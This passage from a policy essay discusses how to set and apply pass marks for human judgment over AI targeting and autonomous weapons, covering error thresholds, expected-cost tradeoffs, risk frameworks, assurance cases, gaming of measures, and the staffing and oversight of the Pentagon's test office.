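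This method treats the present level of human error as acceptable. The result also depends on which people the testers choose, since a skilled analyst with ten minutes per target sets a much higher standard than a tired one with 20 seconds. Harm can also rise even if the error rate stays the same or falls. A unit that makes 20 strikes a day and gets 5 percent of them wrong hits one wrong target a day. If the software lets it make 100 strikes a day with 4 percent wrong, it passes the test but hits four wrong targets a day.

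Officials could instead set a maximum rate of unintended engagements, such as one in 1,000 launches of the loitering munition. Supporting that figure would take about 3,000 trials without an unintended engagement. In choosing the rate, officials would be deciding how many unintended engagements to accept in return for using the weapon. At one in 1,000, a military that launches 200 munitions a year should expect one unintended engagement every five years, while a military that launches 20,000 should expect 20 a year.

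A unit can also stay under the maximum without exercising any judgment. If the recommendation system makes 50 wrong proposals in 1,000 and the operators catch 40, ten wrong targets get through. If an update cuts the wrong proposals to ten and the operators stop checking, ten still get through.

Weighing the expected cost of wrong strikes against that of missed threats takes both kinds of mistake into account. Two crews might each review 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong:

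| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets approved | 10 | 5 |
| Real launchers rejected | 10 | 60 |
| Cost if a wrong strike is 9 times as bad as a missed launcher | 100 | 105 |
| Cost if it is 20 times as bad | 210 | 160 |

Crew A does better at a ratio of nine and Crew B does better at 20, so the ranking depends on how someone weighs the civilians in a mislabelled truck against the soldiers a surviving launcher might kill. Political leaders ought to make that comparison. If they don't, an analyst may make it for them by choosing the ratio.

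Fixed minimums rule out such trades. For example, the Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft of the defence bill would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Under that ban, no amount of accuracy could justify an exception. For the recommendation system, a minimum might be that nobody may approve a target without looking at a current image of it. Supporters of that minimum have to accept that a launcher may sometimes fire while the operator waits for the image.

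| Pass mark | Value choice behind it | Who would probably make it |
|---|---|---|
| As good as trained people alone | Today's level of human error is acceptable | Testers who choose the comparison group |
| Maximum rate of unintended engagements | How many mistaken attacks the weapon is worth | Senior Pentagon officials |
| Expected cost | How many missed threats are as bad as one wrong strike | Political leaders or, by default, an analyst |
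| Fixed minimums | Some protections should hold even when breaking them would save lives | Legislators or treaty negotiators |

Officials might combine these methods by rejecting any system that fails a minimum or exceeds the maximum rate, then using expected cost to choose among the rest.

### Thresholds from risk management

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adapt a framework from climate policy to this problem. They separate the size of a risk (the likelihood and severity of the harm combined) from a community's risk appetite (how much risk it will take to get what it wants).

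Blanchard and colleagues' illustrative matrix has five levels of severity and five bands of likelihood, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Major harm counts as a low risk if its likelihood is below 0.2, a high risk between 0.2 and 0.6, and an extreme risk above that. These bands are much too wide for setting a pass mark. A weapon with a one-in-six chance of causing major harm would be rated a low risk, the same as one with a one-in-10,000 chance. Blanchard and colleagues offer the matrix only as a starting point and acknowledge that critics have found many faults in such tools.

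Their adjustment for background knowledge is more useful. It can give a low probability based on weak evidence the same rating as a higher probability based on strong evidence. Suppose trials put the likelihood of major harm at 0.15, and engineers then retrain the model. That estimate describes the old version, and nobody has one for the new version. An assessor could therefore move the weapon up one band, from low risk to high, until testers have examined the new version. An opaque system might also start one band higher, because engineers can't check the trial results against its design.

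To compare a risk with a community's appetite for it, Blanchard and colleagues borrow the Weight Formula of the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

Weight = (I × A) / (C × B)

I is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle, such as sparing civilians, and C is how much the weapon would serve a competing interest, such as national security. A and B are the general importance the community gives to the principle and to the interest. A higher result favours protecting the principle. If I is 4, C is 2, and the community values both equally, the result is 2. A government that considers security twice as important would get 1, which favours neither side. Governments can use the formula to find where they disagree, but not to decide who is right. Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign actual values, partly because people could see them as arbitrary.

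Fixed minimums can also depend on an undefined threshold. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. The requirement to explain would be hardest for opaque weapons to meet. Blanchard and colleagues point out that predictability is a matter of degree, so someone would still have to define "sufficiently". They also think a very unpredictable weapon might be acceptable if it could do almost no harm.

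They want a forum of armed forces, civilians, humanitarian organizations and others to set the thresholds, though they admit it is hard to say who belongs to a global community. The people who live near likely targets have the most to lose and may be the least able to attend.

### Building an assurance case

After choosing pass marks, officials need a way to decide whether the combined evidence meets them. They can use an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to its supporting evidence and states the assumptions behind that link. British regulators have required a version of this argument, the safety case, for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s.

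For the recommendation system, the overall claim might be that the operators in this unit exercise enough judgment over the targets that version 5 proposes, in the northern sector, at up to 40 proposals an hour. Four narrower claims could support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding: operators know where version 5 goes wrong | Their forecasts of its errors beat a simple average in every type of terrain | The tests covered the places where they will work | The unit moves to a port, and no test included ships or cranes |
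| Error detection: operators reject at least 80 percent of wrong proposals | Results from errors planted in ordinary simulator shifts | Planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones | Blind checks of real proposals show that operators catch only half |
| Influence: operators improve on the software's decisions | On the same cases, the crew has a lower expected cost than the software alone | A rejection stops the strike | Commanders routinely overrule rejections |
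| Currency: the evidence still applies | Version records, drift monitoring and reruns of the reference cases | Someone investigates the alarms | A re-test trigger occurs, such as a jump in errors near farms |

An inspector can check each row separately. If commanders overrule rejections, better operator training won't make the claim about influence true. If the currency claim fails, the other three may still be true, but their evidence comes from a version or a setting that no longer exists.

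The argument is weaker than any one of its four claims because it needs all of them to be true. If each claim has a 90 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. But the claims are unlikely to be independent. Testers would probably use the same labelled images to score forecasts, plant errors and compare the crew with the software, so one batch of wrong labels could undermine three claims at once.

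The developer or unit that writes the case wants it to succeed, so someone else should look for ways to defeat it. Senator Kelly's bill, S. 4682, would require an independent "red-team" assessment of certain autonomous weapons, in which testers attack the weapon with jamming, spoofing and other manipulation. A similar team could challenge the case's claims about people, for example by designing decoys that it expects to fool both the software and the operators.

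### Why a profile is safer than one number

A weighted score can hide a missing safeguard, and an average of test results can hide a weakness in the same way. These two units have the same average:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught in a short test with many errors | 84% | 97% |
| Errors caught on ordinary shifts | 80% | 54% |
| Correct proposals accepted | 85% | 98% |
| Average | 83% | 83% |

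Units A and B have different weaknesses, but a commander who saw only their averages would treat them alike. Unit B's operators are very good at spotting errors when they expect them but miss almost half on ordinary shifts, so they probably need shorter shifts or more variety. Unit A's operators stay alert but reject too many real targets, so they may need more practice with the software.

Testers still have to turn a unit's profile into a pass or fail decision. If a unit must reach a separate minimum on each of eight measures, and a good unit has a 5 percent chance of failing each one by bad luck, about a third of good units will fail at least one. Testers could let units retake the tests they failed, but a weak unit with a 20 percent chance of passing on each attempt would have a 49 percent chance of passing within three attempts. Testers should limit the number of retakes and use new cases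 each time.

### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. If a unit's readiness rating depended on viewing time, operators could leave every video open for 30 seconds. Commanders could reduce the recorded number of unintended engagements by describing their intentions more vaguely. None of this requires much dishonesty, because sensible instructors train people for what the test covers.

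Planted errors are harder to game, but training can distort the results too. Suppose a month of practice raises the share of errors that operators catch from 70 to 95 percent for decoys used in earlier tests, but leaves it at 50 percent for new kinds. A test with only old decoys would overstate their progress. Testers should keep some kinds of error out of training and report those results separately, since an enemy will also use decoys that the operators haven't practised on. They should also choose operators at random, so that a unit can't send only its best crew.

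Programmes can avoid tests altogether. In August 2026, Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter from lawmakers citing the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO was concerned that the armed services might be using the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes, to escape operational testing. As of February, the Pentagon's test office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts.

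### Who could apply the standard

S. 4682 would give the job to that office's head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Before the Pentagon could field a weapon such as the loitering munition, the director would have to certify that it had passed its tests and that it "allows for ultimate human responsibility". The bill sets no pass mark for human responsibility. But the director would have to publish benchmarks, unclassified as far as practicable, so outsiders could see the standard even if the scores stayed secret. The recommendation system would not need the certificate.

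The office has the independence for this work, but it may not have enough staff. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, and it reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary of Defense. After the Secretary ordered a reorganization in May 2025, the office's authorized civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). (The lawmakers' letter gives a higher starting figure, 126.) The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

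The reorganization also ended contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, where Green and colleagues had proposed more objective tests of situation awareness. Senator Warren's office reports that for about two months some staff could not use the institute's central store of test data.

Congress gave the office $336.1 million for fiscal year 2026. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) requests $112.4 million for 2027, though the law now requires the Secretary to request enough for the director to carry out the office's duties. An office that struggles to oversee tests of machines is unlikely to take on regular tests of operators as well. It would be more realistic for each service to test its own operators and for the office to audit a random sample of the results.

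The final text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on the office's deputy directors, access to its annual reports and regional test hubs. The reports had disappeared from the office's website by the end of July. The House Armed Services Committee had proposed the hubs, along with a central record of government, university and company facilities where the military could run tests. More facilities would help, but the Pentagon would still need independent people to judge the results.

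#### The testing methods the White House ordered

The standard methods for testing national security AI were due on October 3. The White House told the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence to submit them to two senior White House officials for review before publication, "where appropriate". It is unclear whether any have been published since. The order allows for classified methods, so officials could have met the deadline without publishing any.

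The order concerns AI systems and does not require a way to test the people who use them. The same memorandum calls for a plan that includes a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money. Testers could use such a range to run crews and software together, but the order does not require this.

#### Notices of waivers

A 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days when the Pentagon waives the senior review of an autonomous weapon. The notice must describe the weapon and give the waiver's reason and expected duration. It must be unclassified but may include a classified annex.

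Congress may therefore learn of a waiver a month after troops start using the weapon, and the law gives it no veto. The notice doesn't have to include whether anyone tested the operators, but Congress could require that by adding a sentence to the law. Congress could also require notice when a commander uses a recommendation system with operators who failed a test. The commander could still act in an emergency, but Congress would know about the decision.

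### The case against formal pass marks

Critics of formal standards worry that they would keep useful weapons from troops. The White House memorandum says earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. Blanchard and colleagues favour regulation but also count over-regulation as a risk, because the weapons it blocks might comply with the law of war better than the alternatives. For example, if a new system would prevent two civilian deaths a month, delaying it six months for testing would mean 12 more civilian deaths.

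Pass marks can also reward people who are good at writing documents. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had been little more than a paperwork exercise, whose writers assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An assurance case for a targeting system could fail in the same way, and secrecy would make the failure easier to hide.

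The estimate of 12 lives assumes that the system works as well as its developers expect, which nobody knows before testing it. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz assess the White House memorandum in separate essays. Nguyen, a former NSA official, reads it as requiring both speed and safeguards, and argues that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues that accountability works only if the people who enforce it respect institutional checks. On that view, having fewer testers could delay new weapons as well as make them less safe, since programmes would wait longer to be assessed.

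The objection about paperwork is a good reason to base pass marks on what operators do, because a unit can't show that it catches 80 percent of errors it has never seen just by filling out forms. Officials could also reduce delays by approving systems in stages. Operators who had passed tests only on desert scenes could start using the recommendation system in deserts, at 20 proposals an hour, while testers prepared cases from towns and farmland. If an enemy offensive made even that too slow, the military could waive the remaining tests for 60 days and tell Congress why.
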